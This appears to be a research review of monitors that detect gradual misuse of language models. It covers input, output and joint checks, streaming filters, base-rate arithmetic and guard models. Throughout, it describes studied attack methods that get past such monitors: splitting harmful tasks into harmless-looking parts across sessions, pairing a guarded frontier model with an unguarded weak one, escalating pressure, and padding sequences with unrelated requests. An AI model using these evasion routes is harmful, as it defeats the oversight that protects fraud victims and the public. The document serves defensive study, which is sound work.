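# Monitoring user inputs, model outputs or both to catch gradual misuse of language models

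## What is gradual misuse, and what can a monitor read?

Gradual misuse of a language model means pursuing a harmful goal through several steps that may each look harmless alone. A user can make ordinary requests, receive ordinary answers, and still get most of what a fraud or a break-in requires. Companies that run language models look for such misuse with monitors, which score traffic separately from the answering model's own judgement and can block it or send it for review. An input monitor reads only what the user sends, an output monitor reads only what the model produces, and a joint monitor judges the model's answer together with the requests that led to it.

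OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes misuse that consisted largely of office writing. The operators of a group of ChatGPT accounts used the model to write résumés, cover letters and online profiles for job applicants who did not exist. They also invented people to serve as references. They appear to have used the model to answer interview questions, and after apparently getting a job they asked it for code and for help with messages to colleagues. Their methods resembled a scheme that Microsoft and Google had tentatively tied to North Korea. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts.

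Honest applicants often ask models for tailored résumés. This one was fraudulent because the applicant was fictitious, a fact that need not appear in the request or the answer. Some requests came closer to exposing the scheme, such as those for cover stories to explain why a new employee avoided video calls. But much of the work had no such marker, and the same is true of other frauds. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that scammers posing as law firms used ChatGPT most often for translation. The Cambodian network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) used ChatGPT to translate messages, write promotional text and draft staff announcements.

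### Three forms

In escalation, a user moves a conversation by small steps from harmless requests to harmful ones. *HoneyTrap* (2026) presents a defence against such attacks and tests it on a dialogue that opens with general political commentary, moves on to hints of misconduct and calls for scrutiny, and ends in an openly malicious request. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a known attack that begins innocently and then steers the model using its own earlier replies.

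Decomposition splits one harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so a conversation built this way may never contain a harmful message. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a decomposition as a set of requests that together accomplish the harmful intent, though no single request does. The harmful tasks in their benchmark have three to thirteen parts, with a median of seven.

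A user can also spread the parts over several conversations or accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers with thirty targets used an outside program to divide their operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and gave these to separate sessions of Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic recognised the operation by piecing together evidence from different sessions. The job fraud is another example, and its operators may have divided the work among people as well as accounts. OpenAI's June 2025 follow-up, also titled *Deceptive Employment Scheme*, distinguishes core operators, who tried to automate the résumés, from likely contractors, who filled in the applications.

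Escalation eventually produces evidence of misuse in an individual message. With decomposition in one conversation, the evidence may appear only in the transcript as a whole. If the parts are split across accounts, it may not appear in any single transcript.

### Where a monitor can act

Suppose one of the fraudsters asks the model to tailor a résumé to a job listing. The service can check the exchange at four points, and what it can read at each point depends on the kind of monitor it uses.

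| Point | Input monitor | Output monitor | Joint monitor | What a block can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The new request | Nothing new | The new request | The whole answer |
| While the answer streams | Nothing new | The answer so far | The request and the answer so far | The rest of the answer |
| After generation, before delivery | Nothing new | The whole answer | The request and the whole answer | The whole answer |
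| Afterwards, in the logs | Stored requests | Stored answers | Stored exchanges | Later requests only |

A check before generation is the earliest option and saves the computation of generating an answer that the user will never receive. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful picture stories that users build up one image at a time, recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in order and judge their accumulated meaning before each new image. However, a monitor that runs before generation has to predict the answer, and the model might refuse or give only generalities.

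Most chat services display an answer while the model is still writing it, token by token (a token is a word or other short piece of text, often part of a word). A streaming monitor scores the unfinished text. *PGuard* (2026) gives a verdict on the request before the answer starts, then a running score on the answer, with a separate threshold for each. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two kinds of error in streaming monitors to judging without the rest of the answer. They stop sensitive but harmless text, and they let some attacks through. Checking sentence by sentence gives the monitor more context than checking every token. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that its sentence-level monitor caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones.

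A user may see offending text before the filter catches it, depending on how the service handles the stream. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), the documentation for Amazon's model-hosting service, describes a default mode that holds back each chunk of text until the filter has checked it. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous mode, which doesn't wait for the check.

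A service can also check the complete answer before delivering it. The user waits longer, but the monitor can read the whole answer and still withhold all of it. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) places its monitor at this point to stop a conversation at the closure turn, the first turn at which delivering the answer would give the user enough to carry out the harmful goal. Blocking earlier cuts off people who may have had no bad purpose, while after the closure turn the user already has enough to do the harm. Since the closure turn depends on what the model discloses, two users who send identical requests can reach it at different turns, and one of them may never reach it.

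Log review happens too late to stop the answer being reviewed, but it has the most material to work with and gives people time to examine it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes investigators who examine suspicious activity, attribute it where they can, and ban the accounts. Through automated safeguards and such investigations, Anthropic found and banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Some leads come from other companies. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of translation, code changes and website building, where the same text could come from an honest user or a criminal. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across interactions.

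### Which side, and how much history

The label "input monitor" specifies which side of the conversation a system reads, but not how much of the history it uses. An input monitor could judge each request alone, all the requests in a conversation, or everything an account has sent in a month. Output monitors have the same range, and a joint monitor could score one request with its answer and then discard both. Discussions of monitoring often conflate these two choices, which can confuse comparisons between monitors. If an input monitor with a full transcript beats an output monitor that reads one answer at a time, the difference may be due to the transcript rather than to reading inputs.

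Pramod and colleagues describe every monitor by three components: its view (the part of the record it reads), its cadence (the messages at which it gives a score) and its scoring rule. The view covers both which side of the conversation the monitor reads and how much of the history. One of the monitors they test reads only the assistant's current message, another reads everything up to that point, and a third group reads the accumulated messages from the user and from tools.

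A stateful monitor keeps evidence from earlier messages, conversations or accounts and uses it in later judgements. It need not store whole transcripts. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a compact running record of how far a session's topic has drifted, what the model has disclosed and whether its refusals have softened. Past outputs are also useful because, as *THRD* (2026) points out, one partly helpful answer is rarely a violation but can show where a conversation is heading.

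A monitor that keeps state across conversations needs some way to tell which ones belong together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes a stable account or identifier under which the provider can collect a user's past requests and answers. It uses the job fraud to show why this is necessary, but that example fits a per-account record poorly because the fraud ran across dozens of accounts.

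### Measuring a monitor

Most monitors produce a score and flag cases that score above a threshold set by the operator. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot reduce either, so a recall figure means little without the false positive rate. Choosing the threshold well can matter as much as building a more complex monitor. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* that a simple score with a carefully calibrated threshold was competitive with more elaborate statistical methods on mathematical reasoning and simulated attacks.

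AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A large service can only use thresholds strict enough to flag few harmless cases. Two monitors with the same AUC can perform very differently at those thresholds.

Because misuse is rare, most of the conversations a monitor flags can be harmless even when its error rates are low. If 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 90 of the harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its roughly 1,090 flags will be correct.

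Many published results fall well short of even this. At SentGuard's false positive rate of 7.41%, the same million conversations would yield about 74,000 false flags. That rate comes from safety benchmarks, where borderline cases are common, so everyday traffic would probably trigger the monitor less often. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate below 10%, which would allow up to 100,000 false flags here. They avoid the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, because it shifts with the proportion of harmful cases, which is far higher in benchmarks than in real traffic. The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues goes further than most by mixing its attacks with up to 100 times as many harmless conversations, but the example above has about 10,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Their stateful monitor kept its advantage over a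 standard one as the harmless traffic grew, but the advantage narrowed.

Detection and false-positive rates also depend on the unit being counted. Brown and colleagues treat a whole campaign of misuse as caught if the monitor denies any harmful request in it, and they count false positives per harmless conversation. For streaming monitors, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts an answer as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any point while the model writes. Each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless twenty-message conversations. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that figure, but per-message and per-conversation rates are still not comparable.

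The harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. Refusing a thousand honest people is worse than queuing a thousand conversations for review, though review takes staff and exposes private conversations to them. Many systems therefore use a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one that needs more. Suppose a second monitor in the example kept 80 of the 90 correct flags and cleared 950 of the 1,000 false ones. Then 80 of the remaining 130 flags would be right, about 62%, but the system would miss ten more cases.

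### Guard models

Much of the current technology descends from guard models, which are language models trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), an influential early example from Meta, was designed to replace moderation tools made for online comments. Those tools enforced fixed policies, ran on small models, and did not distinguish the risk in a user's request from the risk in a model's reply. Llama Guard uses one model to assess each separately, with the policy written into its instructions. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The request is safe, but the reply falls under criminal planning.

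Llama Guard receives the user's question along with the reply when it makes that second judgement. What the guard-model literature calls "response classification" can therefore be joint monitoring in the sense used here. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's exchange classifier, which applies joint monitoring to answers that the model is still generating.

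Llama Guard could accept conversations of several turns, but its training data contained little that would help it recognize gradual misuse. Inan and colleagues built its 13,997 labelled prompts and responses by taking only the first human message from each conversation in an existing dataset and generating new replies. Later guard models were trained on far more data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of over 1.19 million samples, an added "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, and a version that checks answers token by token. The main version receives the dialogue as context, but its verdict still applies to a single message, either the user's latest request or the assistant's response.

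## Why do checks on single messages miss a task split into harmless parts?

Decomposition splits a task into parts that are enough together but not alone, and honest work is often split the same way. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who plans a robot by asking separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions do not resemble each other, and no single answer would produce a robot. If the project were forbidden, a check on each question would miss it, because the project is only recognizable from the whole set.

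*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) illustrates the problem with three capabilities, one of which is forbidden. Anyone who holds the other two gains the forbidden one. Two agents that each hold one of the permitted capabilities are safe separately but can gain the forbidden one together, so testing each component alone cannot guarantee that the combination is safe. The paper also found that this kind of dependency is common. In 900 recorded runs of tool-using systems from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once, so a monitor cannot treat such a step as a warning sign in itself.

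A monitor that reads one message at a time must give identical text the same score, whether a fraudster or an honest applicant wrote it. If every part of every harmful task were a perfect copy of honest traffic, recall would equal the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC would be 0.5. Real parts are rarely perfect copies, so detection in practice depends on how much of the harmful goal shows in each part.

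### Answers divide in the same way

Checking the model's answers instead of the user's requests does not avoid the problem, as Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship*. They treat a forbidden text w as a collection of pieces e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that specifies how the pieces fit together, so that w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}). A filter checks whether each string belongs to a permitted set. If the user obtains each piece in a separate conversation, every piece can pass, and the filter has no access to the other pieces or to S. They call this a mosaic prompt. They credit Isaac Asimov in a footnote, because he imagined several robots each performing an innocent-looking step in a poisoning.

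Glukhov and colleagues reason that a permissible answer will usually come from a permissible request, so the argument also applies to checks on requests. It also covers a joint monitor that scores each request together with its answer but keeps no record of either, since an honest user could have had the same exchange. The argument assumes that the pieces arrive in separate contexts, so it doesn't apply if they all appear in one conversation and the monitor reads the whole transcript.

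The user's knowledge also limits splitting, because they have to know how the task is structured and which pieces to ask for. Any useful model will produce single letters, so a user could request any text one letter at a time, but only if they already had the text. Smaller pieces look more innocent, but they also tell the user less that they don't already know. Splitting is therefore most useful to someone who understands roughly how a task fits together and needs help with the difficult parts. Some users may also be able to get the plan from the model.

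### How far the impossibility results reach

*LLM Censorship* also contains two theorems that sound stronger but are not about splitting. One rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. A filter for harmful code therefore cannot be right about every program. But the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, and it does not indicate how often a filter would be wrong about the programs people request.

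The other theorem concerns disguised answers. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its text and that the user may be able to reverse it when the filter cannot. If an output filter had to be certain of its decisions, it would then have to permit everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues accept that this strict result does not apply to a filter that reads both requests and answers, so the choice of monitor does matter here. However, they expect mosaic prompts to work against that filter too.

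In *Position*, a revised version of the paper, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that attackers may not reliably find the undecidable cases and that demanding verifiability may be "overly conservative". But they think attackers could use mosaic prompts reliably.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) reach a broader conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Assuming that certain cryptographic puzzles exist, they construct models for which no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also show that a filter on answers can fail even if it reads the prompt and answer together and runs for longer than the model. But the theorems show only that such models can exist, and the paper describes their behaviour as contrived, whereas a user can split a task without cryptography or an unusual model.

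### How much does each answer give away?

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, ask how much an answer helps a malicious user instead of whether the answer is permissible. Some attackers need to force a particular forbidden output, and a filter can look for that output. Others only need to work out a forbidden conclusion, which they may be able to do from permitted answers. To measure this help, the paper compares the probability that the user assigns to the correct answer to a harmful question before the exchange (p₀) and after it (p₁):

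leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The logarithm measures the proportional change in belief, and multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to changes that leave the user confident. Rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first scores 1.98 and the second scores 0.02.

To guarantee safety, a provider would set a ceiling on expected leakage. Leakage counts only changes in belief about forbidden conclusions, and the expectation averages over the answers the model might give. The ceiling has to hold for the worst question a user could ask and the worst prior beliefs. Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that keeps each exchange under a ceiling ε but has no memory of earlier exchanges. They prove that k exchanges leak at most k × ε, plus a term for dependence between the answers. That term is zero when the truth fully determines each answer, in which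 case seven answers could leak up to seven times the amount allowed for one.

Even this bound is too optimistic. Suppose there are three possible explanations: a forbidden one with a probability of 1%, and two harmless ones with 49.5% each. If the forbidden explanation is true, two answers each rule out a different harmless one. Either answer alone raises the probability of the forbidden explanation from 1% to about 2%, with an expected leakage of 0.0068. Together they raise it to 100%, with an expected leakage of 0.046, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.0137. The bound holds for ordinary mutual information, which counts changes in belief about every conclusion, but it can fail for a measure that counts only changes in belief about forbidden ones.

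The paper also calculates how much less useful a model would be if leakage were guaranteed to stay within the ceiling. Its proposed filter gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe reply, such as an empty one. The value of t is the ceiling divided by the most leakage any question could cause, up to a maximum of 1. If the worst question could leak 0.5 and the ceiling were 0.05, t would be 0.1, and honest users would get a real answer one time in ten.

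That calculation assumes that the provider knows which questions are harmful and what attackers already believe, and that safe replies leak nothing and are worthless to honest users. A real service could often give a useful partial answer, so honest users would lose less. A more general theorem in the paper caps what an honest user can learn under any filter that meets the ceiling. The cap gets tighter as the user's question overlaps more with the harmful one, so it mainly affects people such as security researchers, who need much the same information as attackers. The cap applies to filters that guarantee the ceiling, and a monitor that tolerates some misses can let more through.

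Reducing leakage without eliminating it mostly just delays an attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, prove that the minimum number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information each one leaks, so halving the leak doubles the minimum. In their experiments, which covered other kinds of attack, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the text of the answers, but a few dozen when they could see the model's full reasoning.

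Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while a guard model checked its inputs and outputs. They used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the guard model flagged when they were submitted whole. A smaller model broke each question into about six parts and combined the answers. They compared this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. On the biology questions, with Mistral-7B as the attacking model, splitting had a leakage score of 0.95 and triggered 0.34 flags per attack, while the jailbreak scored 0.43 and triggered 1.15. Splitting also leaked more and triggered fewer flags on the chemistry questions, but with Mistral-7B the difference in leakage was not statistically significant.

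### Testing a detector on the parts

Those questions came from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown and colleagues argue that WMDP is a poor test of misuse because leading models answer nearly all of its questions when asked directly. A user has no reason to split up a question that the model will already answer. They therefore generated thousands of new questions and kept those that safety-trained models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several strong models gave the same answer to. Only about 1% met all three criteria, including 50 in biology.

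The researchers gave individual prompts to Llama-Guard-3-8B, a later model in the Llama Guard series, to see whether a monitor could recognise the parts. They labelled each prompt according to the question it came from. Prompts from WMDP were labelled safe, because leading models almost never refuse its questions, and those from the new, refused questions were labelled unsafe. The researchers then trained the detector on 20% of the prompts from each group and tested it again.

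| Type of prompt | AUC before training | AUC after training on the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of a split question | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |

On the parts, the original detector did only a little better than guessing. Training helped, but under conditions that favoured the defender, since one small model had generated all the attacks. Such scores are hard to use. When one prompt in ten was harmful, scoring prompts individually at 90% recall produced flags that were correct only 15.6% of the time. This implies that the monitor flagged about 54% of the harmless prompts. (The paper's column for false positive rates actually gives the share of flags that were wrong.)

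The labels make these results harder to interpret. Part of a refused question may be harmless, so nothing in its text would justify calling it unsafe. But the safe and unsafe prompts came from different sets of questions, so the detector may have learned differences in topic or difficulty as well as harm. Both sets also cover hazardous subjects, which makes them harder to tell apart than requests about fraud and requests for recipes. The AUC of 0.60 is therefore evidence that splitting hides a goal better than a jailbreak does, but it doesn't show how well the detector would perform on everyday traffic.

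Splitting did not remove every trace of the goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42.0% of the parts, and GPT-5 answered only 48.3%. Liao and colleagues got answers much more often when they divided each of 600 harmful goals into five neutrally worded questions. Across eight models, about 90% of the answers contained no refusal. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and 19.2% in part, and partial refusals can still contain useful fragments. The two studies used different goals and models, so the wording cannot explain the whole difference. Still, a monitor's success depends on how well the attacker disguises the parts.

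### Where the parts come together

A model provider may not see the most incriminating step of a harmful task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks combine difficult but innocent work with easy but malicious work. A user can give the innocent work to a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and the rest to a weaker model without effective safeguards.

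One test used 300 examples in which the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of cases, as judged by GPT-4. Llama alone succeeded in no more than about 3%, and Claude alone never did. Claude contributed ordinary, secure code, so even a perfect monitor of its individual answers would have found nothing wrong.

The weaker model can be an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, with no company monitoring the exchange. Brown and colleagues note that modest additional training can also remove such a model's safety training. A person can also do the final assembly, as the likely contractors did in the job fraud.

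To isolate what the guarded model contributes, the same study defines misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

On the biology questions, GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked directly and 45.3% when the questions were split, or 50.6% with a better splitting method. Most of that jump is not uplift, because refusals count as failures and push the direct score below random guessing. The correct baseline is the weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose direct score was close to guessing. When Qwen carried out the entire procedure without a stronger model, it scored 28% to 33%, so GPT-5's answers added perhaps 12 to 23 percentage points.

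Uplift shrinks as the attacker's own model improves. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 73% both alone and with help from GPT-5, while help from Gemini 2.5 added 12 points. Llama-3.1-405B gained 37 points with help from GPT-5, partly because it refused many of the questions when asked directly. A provider's monitor can prevent only the help that the provider's own model adds. If an attacker can already run an equally capable model, that help may be no more than faster hardware or better tools.

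Improving a model can make this kind of misuse more effective. Liao and colleagues compare two risks: that a deployed model's answers to permitted questions combine into something forbidden, and that ideal answers drawn from the training data would do so. They prove that the two risks differ by at most √(½ × the sum of the model's excess losses on the parts), where excess loss measures how far the model falls short of predicting its training data perfectly. With five parts and an excess loss of 0.01 on each, the risks are within about 16 percentage points of each other. A better model's risk therefore comes closer to the risk already present in the data, though the theorem does not say that the risk must rise. In the paper's experiments, a panel of language models judged that larger Qwen3 and Gemma3 models could give more harmful help than smaller ones under the same splitting procedure.

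### How weak evidence adds up

If each part carries a little evidence of misuse, a monitor could in principle combine it. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is pursuing a harmful goal, as in the earlier base-rate example, and that such a user is 1.5 times as likely as an honest one to send each of seven requests. If the requests are independent, the monitor can multiply the prior odds by 1.5 for each request, or by about 17 in total.

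| Strength of each request | Probability of misuse after one request | After seven requests | Requests needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 0.015% | 0.17% | 23 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.03% | 18% | 9 |

If each request provides evidence of 1.5 to 1 for misuse, the probability of misuse after seven requests is about 0.17%, far too low to justify blocking anyone. At 3 to 1 it is about 18%, which might justify a human review. A monitor that reads one message at a time is limited to the first column of probabilities, however many requests the user sends. Tasks in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues typically have seven parts, so a monitor that gets only modest evidence from each part could still be far from certain when the task is complete.

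Real requests are not independent, so multiplying their ratios can seriously overstate the evidence. A biology student who asks one question about a pathogen will probably ask several more. If all seven requests look suspicious only because they share that topic, the later ones add almost no evidence, and the combined ratio may be closer to 1.5 than to 17. Ordinary requests can also count as evidence of innocence. A monitor that averages over all of a user's requests may rate someone who sends many ordinary ones as safer, which is one reason Brown and colleagues also tested a buffer that keeps each user's most suspicious prompts.

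Dependence between requests can also strengthen the evidence. Many honest people ask for help with a résumé, some draft a reference for a colleague, and a few want a polite excuse for keeping their camera off. Hardly any need all three for the same job applicant, so the combination can be much more suspicious than the product of the separate ratios suggests.

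## How much can be told from the user's requests alone?

An input monitor that keeps a user's requests can look for suspicious combinations before the model writes anything. If it recognises the job fraud at the third request, the model never drafts the third document. The monitor delays only the start of the answer, after which the service can send each word as the model produces it. The delay can be short. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) timed a range of monitors on single prompts, and the one that detected the most harmful requests took about 0.19 seconds per prompt.

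Users also reveal in their requests what they want an answer for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI policy under which a model should refuse a user who clearly expresses harmful intent, even if the information is general enough to give to anyone else. If the model answered anyway, a monitor that read only the answer would find nothing wrong with it. The request is still evidence about the user even when the model refuses.

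*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* reports some of the best results for an input monitor. Each story in the study spans two to five images, and the safeguards built into five image generators rarely interrupted them, with between 2.2% and 6.2% of attempts failing for any reason. The researchers then placed a general-purpose language model in front of the generator and showed it all of the user's prompts so far before each new image. It caught 107 of 110 hateful stories (97.3%) and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones (1.82%). The harmless stories were close copies of the hateful ones with the hostility removed, so the model could not tell them apart by subject matter alone.

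In a second test, the user supplied the first image, and the monitor checked it along with the prompts. It caught 92.6% of 969 hateful stories and raised no false alarms on 990 harmless ones. A detector trained to judge the finished images caught 78.9% of the same hateful stories, and the best method of that kind caught 80.2%. The prompts probably helped because they make explicit what the pictures only imply. In the paper's sample story, the last prompt contains a contemptuous line of dialogue, while the harmless version has a pleasant remark in the same place. A user who splits a fraud across several requests does not have to write anything so revealing.

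### Rereading the list

Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, apply the same idea to a wider range of tasks. Their monitor, a small language model, receives the user's requests but not the answers. It assesses whether the first request suggests that the user is pursuing a harmful goal. If it doesn't flag the request, the answering model responds. With each new request, the monitor assesses all the requests so far together, until it flags them or the user stops.

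A language model that reads the whole list of requests can recognise a suspicious combination, such as the résumé, reference and camera excuse in the job fraud. It does not need to score how suspicious each request is separately, so it avoids treating related requests as independent evidence.

Over a task with seven requests, a monitor that rereads the earlier requests each time a new one arrives reads 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 requests, while a monitor that checks each message once reads seven. For n requests the total is n(n + 1)/2, so a session of 100 requests would require 5,050 readings. Leaving out the answers gives the monitor less text to read, since answers are often much longer than requests, but each reading still has to use little compute.

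To test the method, Chen and colleagues built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks covering question answering, image generation and tasks for agents (models that act through software tools). Each task has a version split into harmless-looking parts. The agent portion has 582 harmful sequences and 583 harmless ones, and a label on each harmful sequence marks the request at which the harm becomes achievable.

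Without a monitor, the split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. As the monitor, a small model with carefully written instructions had a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's guard model, and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. Chen and colleagues conclude that guarding against this kind of misuse is "surprisingly easy".

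That conclusion depends partly on how the dataset treats timing. A monitor gets credit for any flag at or before the labelled request, so stopping a seven-part task at the first request counts as much as stopping it at the sixth. A monitor is penalised for flagging harmless sequences, but not for flagging a harmful one before there is good evidence. When Pramod and colleagues ran one of the monitor's prompts on agent transcripts, it caught about 94% of harmful tasks at a false positive rate below 10%, but most of its first flags came too early.

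### Unrelated requests in the list

People use one conversation for several things, and someone with a harmful goal can add unrelated requests on purpose. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* (2025), an earlier workshop study by the same team, found that such requests seriously weaken monitoring. The team split 50 agent tasks into parts, which in one example cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%, and asked general-purpose models to infer the user's intention from the parts. The best accuracy was 86%, but it fell sharply when the team mixed in unrelated harmless requests. Neither basic changes to the instructions nor combining several monitors reliably helped, and more capable models were not consistently better. The team called for specialised training.

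The larger study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its small monitor needed only careful instructions, and it held up when the researchers added large numbers of random tasks and used automated methods to search for weaknesses. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and measures of success, so the improvement has no single clear cause. Judging after every request may have helped, because the pattern then has to stay hidden among the unrelated material at every step, not only at the end.

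The harmful requests are still in the list when unrelated ones are added, so a language model can in principle pick out the requests that belong together and ignore the rest. How well it does this probably depends on how much else it has to read. In the version that Pramod and colleagues built, each gap between harmful requests has a 50% chance of receiving a harmless one, so a typical seven-part task, which has six gaps, gains about three unrelated requests. A month of ordinary office work would add many more to the same seven.

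### Pressure in medical conversations

Escalation usually gives an input monitor more evidence than decomposition does, because the user keeps returning to the same subject. *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested escalation with 466 questions that patients might ask a chatbot, covering five kinds of risk, including harmful medical advice and misdiagnosis. After each opening question, another language model played the patient and sent three more messages pressing for an unsafe answer, for example by claiming an emergency or medical training. The share of unsafe answers from GPT-4.1-mini rose from 34.8% at the first message to 78.8% at the fourth.

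The input classifier assigns each message to one of the five risk categories or to a "benign" category. If it detects a risk, it passes the message on with a note that names the category and the behaviour expected of the model. The model reads this note before it answers, and the system does not check the answer.

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers without notes | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
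| Unsafe answers with notes | 17.2% | 46.1% | 29.0% | 26.6% |
| Classifier chose the right category | 95.5% | 62.4% | 52.8% | 48.5% |
| Classifier called a risky message benign | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.5% |

By the fourth message the classifier was choosing the wrong category more than half the time, yet the notes still cut unsafe answers by about two-thirds. Nearly all of its mistakes confused one risk with another, so it still detected a problem, and a note about the wrong risk seems to have made the model more careful anyway. This kind of error would be tolerable in a service that only needs to decide which conversations deserve more attention, but not in one that uses the category to choose a response, such as a referral to a pharmacist.

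False alarms were a bigger problem. The GPT-4.1-mini classifier flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts, and a version that used Claude Sonnet flagged 16. Sheoran and Hao consider the 45% rate unacceptable for clinical use. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, so ordinary patients would probably trigger fewer alarms. A false alarm would also do less harm here than in a system that blocks requests, since patients would still get an answer. But the experiment tested the notes only on hostile conversations, so it is unknown how much they would worsen answers to ordinary questions.

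Two details limit what the study shows about input monitors. The classifier could see the preceding conversation, so it may have had clues from the model's earlier replies. The choice of answering model also made more difference than the classifier did. With the same simulated patient and no notes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers 31.8% of the time at the first message and 4.1% at the fourth, apparently because it treated the repeated pressure as a warning sign.

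### Which model should read the requests?

Chen and colleagues used a general-purpose model with instructions, although companies sell products designed specifically to screen requests. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared the two approaches. Their benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 direct prompts (benign, borderline and harmful) and more than 5,000 versions rewritten as jailbreaks. They asked general models to classify each prompt as harmful or benign and ranked all the systems by a single score:

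BELLS score = ¼ × recall on direct harmful prompts + ¼ × recall on harmful jailbreaks + ½ × (1 − false positive rate on direct benign prompts)

GPT-4 came first with 0.926. NVIDIA's NeMo, the highest-scoring marketed product, scored 0.820 and was GPT-3.5 with a set of instructions. The gap is larger than it looks because a system that never flagged anything would score 0.5.

Several products responded to the form of a prompt more than to its content. They recognised familiar jailbreaks but missed dangerous questions that the user asked plainly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post about the results, adds that some flagged any question in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. Relying on form would be a particular handicap against gradual misuse, where the requests are usually plain and contain no jailbreak to recognise.

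General models sometimes responded to a prompt in a way that conflicted with their own label for it. This happened for about 30% of prompts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and above 50% with Mistral Large. Often the model answered a question that it had classified as harmful. Asking a model to classify requests in a separate step can therefore catch requests that it would otherwise answer.

Commenters on the post objected that using a model to check its own inputs would roughly double the computation. The team replied that a smaller model could monitor a larger one with perhaps 10% more computation, though the team had not tested this. One commenter also thought the benign prompts were too obviously harmless to reveal whether the general models were overcautious.

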